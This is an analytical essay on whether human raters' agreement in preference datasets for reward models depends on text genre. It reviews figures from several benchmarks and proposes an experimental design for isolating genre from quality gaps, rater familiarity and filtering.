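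A pair qualified if at least two of its three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for confounding factors such as a large difference in length. When no annotator scores the two responses equally, at least two must prefer the same one, even if all three choose at random. The score gap therefore accounts for most of the filtering, and a pair can pass even if one annotator disagrees with the other two.

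*Beyond Correctness* reports reward models' accuracy by genre, but this doesn't show how much annotators agreed in each genre. The accuracies vary widely, and much of that variation may be chance. Among the models that assign a single score, accuracy ranges from 18.2 to 81.8 percent, and both extremes occur in Chinese poetry. All but one of the published scores for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that it has only 11 pairs. The two extremes would then be 2 and 9 correct answers. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about one time in 15.

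The order of the genres also changes with the language. The most accurate model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning before it picks a response. Role-playing was its worst genre in English, at 65.5 percent, and its second best in Chinese, at 84.6 percent, which suggests that role-playing is not inherently hard to judge.

Smaller selections from the dataset provide even less evidence about genre. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs, which cover 51 narrower genres, or about five pairs each. If raters agreed on four of five pairs in one narrow genre and three of five in another, the difference would be a single pair.

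*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers a single genre, stories, in more depth. Its test has 1,133 items, each with one preferred story and three others. The paper doesn't give a figure for agreement between people, but two of its counts show how often a decision was difficult. For 624 story ideas, four AI judges ranked stories written by other AI systems. On 230 of these ideas (37 percent), the rankings differed so much that the researchers had people rank the stories instead. For another 600 ideas, annotators checked whether a story by a human writer was better than three AI-written ones. They answered "unsure" for 91 (15 percent), and the researchers dropped those.

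Neither count shows that people disagree more about stories than about other texts, because neither includes another genre for comparison. The first count describes AI judges. The second comes from a leading question, since the researchers had assumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm it. Annotators with mild doubts may have agreed anyway.

Accuracy can also vary widely within fiction. Xia and colleagues tested an existing automatic method for scoring stories on two sets of short stories. It picked the preferred story 94 percent of the time when AI systems had written all four stories, but only 54 percent of the time when a person had written the preferred one. Part of this gap comes from the labels, because AI judges had helped choose the winners in the first set. Still, the 40-point gap is larger than most differences between genres in WritingPreferenceBench.

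### Four domains with nearly the same kappa

A larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), does report agreement between raters for each type of task. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons in four domains. These are subjects and languages more than genres, but the problems of comparison are the same. Kappa, weighted by the size of the disagreement, was 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for computer code and 0.857 for questions in languages other than English.

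These values are so high and so similar mainly because of the filtering. The researchers used the spread filter from HelpSteer2-Preference, which removes outlying grades and the pairs with the largest disagreements. If raters disagreed about code twice as often as about general questions, the filter would remove more code and could leave two sets with similar kappas. The share of pairs removed from each domain would be a better guide to the effect of genre than agreement on the remaining pairs.

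The lower figure for other languages may not reflect more disagreement at all. Weighted kappa compares the squared differences between raters' grades with the differences that chance would produce, and chance produces larger differences when the grades are more spread out. If V is the variance of the grades, then roughly:

average squared difference between two raters = 2 × (1 − kappa) × V

The overall preferences had a standard deviation of 2.04 for general questions and 1.70 for other languages. These figures give an approximate average squared difference between raters of 0.87 for general questions and 0.83 for other languages, so raters in the two domains were about equally far apart. The multilingual raters gave more "slightly better" grades and fewer "much better" grades, which lowered their kappa.

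Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the milder grades. One company managed the raters for the three English-language domains and another managed the multilingual raters, so the two may have trained raters differently. The multilingual prompts also came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and simpler questions may have produced responses that were closer in quality. Rater qualifications also differed by domain, with science raters needing a relevant degree and code raters needing software engineering experience. Code raters had extra instructions to check comments and coding style. Code responses averaged 2,101 characters, compared with 1,157 for multilingual ones.

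### Summaries of posts and news

Summaries should allow a cleaner comparison, because raters can answer the same question about a Reddit post and a news article. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an OpenAI project in which people chose the best of several summaries of each kind of text. Its table of agreement covers the Reddit posts and a task of continuing text in a positive tone, but not the news articles. The researchers and the hired raters picked the same response 38 percent of the time for Reddit summaries and 44 percent of the time for positive continuations. Each figure has a margin of 5 points, so the difference between the tasks could be chance.

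Agreement on Reddit posts was higher in a later project. Stiennon and colleagues estimated in 2020 that raters agreed with researchers on 73 percent of the comparisons in their training data, compared with 38 percent in the 2019 project. Much of this difference comes from the number of options. Raters in 2019 chose among four responses, so two people guessing would match 25 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a choice between two. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.17 in the 2019 project and about 0.46 in the later one. The remaining difference is large, and genre can't explain it because both projects used Reddit posts. The later project trained and supervised its raters much more closely, and its summaries came from different models.

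In the later project, agreement ranged from about 65 to 85 percent, depending on the rater's skill and the difficulty of the pair. A 10-point gap in agreement between Reddit posts and news could therefore have nothing to do with genre unless the study held both factors constant.

### Other causes that look like genre

How hard a pair is to judge depends largely on the gap in quality between its two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1 means that 73 percent of raters prefer the better response, and two raters agree 61 percent of the time. With a gap of 2, agreement rises to 79 percent. If a chatbot writes poems of very uneven quality and consistently good product descriptions, raters will agree more about the poems, even if their tastes in poetry differ more. In WritingPreferenceBench, the median scores of the preferred and rejected responses were 3 and 2 in English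 but 3 and 1 in Chinese. The wider gap in Chinese would be enough to make higher agreement among Chinese annotators unsurprising.

Label frequencies affect agreement on category labels, but they probably don't explain much of the gap between the two story collections. If the values of p calculated earlier are right, kappa would be about 0.18 for *Plotto* and 0.59 for science fiction, so the gap remains after correcting for chance. Label frequencies could still have an indirect effect. Many science fiction events are neutral, such as two characters travelling home to make a report, and if workers routinely mark these as normative, they will agree without having judged anything difficult.

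A sentence can also lose the context that settles its meaning. In one sentence that GPT-2 wrote in the science fiction style, a character shuts a door behind some people and locks it. The sentence is labeled non-normative, but he might be imprisoning them or protecting them. The results from Barrett and colleagues suggest that missing context matters more in some genres than in others. Annotators agreed least about the genre of spoken material, such as conversations and interviews, where a single sentence is often only a few words long.

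The gain from reading a passage probably came from seeing how sentences relate to one another, for instance whether two people are taking turns to speak, rather than from length itself. The correlation between length and a correct answer was only 0.13 among single sentences, and among five-sentence passages it was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In long texts, length may lower agreement by tiring the rater. The stories in *StoryAlign* average about 3,000 words, so an annotator would need about 48 minutes to read all four in an item at 250 words a minute. The project spent about 10,000 dollars on annotation and its software, or roughly 8 dollars per item. Some annotators may well have skimmed, and two people who skim different parts of a story can disagree for reasons unrelated to taste.

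Raters' familiarity with a genre can raise or lower agreement. Someone who has never watched *Star Wars* has to guess what counts as normal in its universe. A fan knows that Thrawn is a villain and may mark whatever he does as non-normative. Five fans would then agree for a reason that has little to do with the act itself, while a group of fans and non-fans would split. Frazier and colleagues replaced some characters' names with pronouns, but Thrawn's name still appears in one of their published examples.

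### How to isolate genre

An experiment on genre would need to hold these other factors constant. The simplest way to control subject matter is to use the same topics in every genre. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes 450 pairs of prompts that do this for a different purpose. For example, one prompt asks for a story about a teacher, and the other asks for an explanation about one. A researcher could extend these pairs to several genres, collect two responses to each prompt, and ask raters which they prefer.

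A study of genre should have every rater judge every genre, in random order and under the same instructions. Otherwise the results would mix the effect of genre with differences between raters, as they do in HelpSteer3. The responses should be complete texts of similar length, so that no genre loses its context. The researcher should also record how well each rater knows each genre, and repeat some pairs on a later day to see whether raters who disagree with each other are consistent with themselves.

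The quality gap is harder to control, because researchers usually measure it with the same preferences they are trying to explain. They could instead create the gap deliberately. When Xia and colleagues needed weaker stories for training, they had a language model rewrite part of a human-written story, such as its ending, and left the rest mostly unchanged. A researcher could make the same damaging change to texts in several genres, perhaps by swapping two paragraphs. The control can't be perfect, because genres differ partly in what counts as a serious fault. Swapping paragraphs does more harm to a detective story than to a list of tips.

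The experiment would also need many pairs. If five raters judge each pair and average agreement is near 68 percent, a researcher would need about 350 pairs per genre to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two genres. This assumes that all pairs are equally contentious. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on others, the researcher would need about 460 per genre. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about a quarter as many pairs in either case. The researcher should not filter any votes before the comparison.

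NarraDetect, a dataset used by Liu and colleagues, comes fairly close to this design. Three trained people rated 394 five-sentence passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs, book reviews and legal contracts, all on the same five-point scales. On average their scores were 0.41 points from the passage's mean, but this figure combines all the genres, and about 20 passages per genre would give only a rough estimate for each. Another limitation is that raters judged how strongly each passage resembled a narrative, for example whether it followed a central character. Nearly everyone would give a legal contract the lowest score, so agreement about contracts would be very high even if the same people disagreed about which contract was better written.

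A developer can decide how many votes to buy for poems and how many for product descriptions by measuring agreement on each as users will encounter them, without isolating the effect of genre. The cause of disagreement matters when the developer wants to raise agreement or decide whether to preserve the disagreement. If raters split over poems because they saw only the first stanza, showing them the whole poem may help. If they still split after reading all of it, and each gives the same answer a week later, the reward model probably needs to represent more than one audience.
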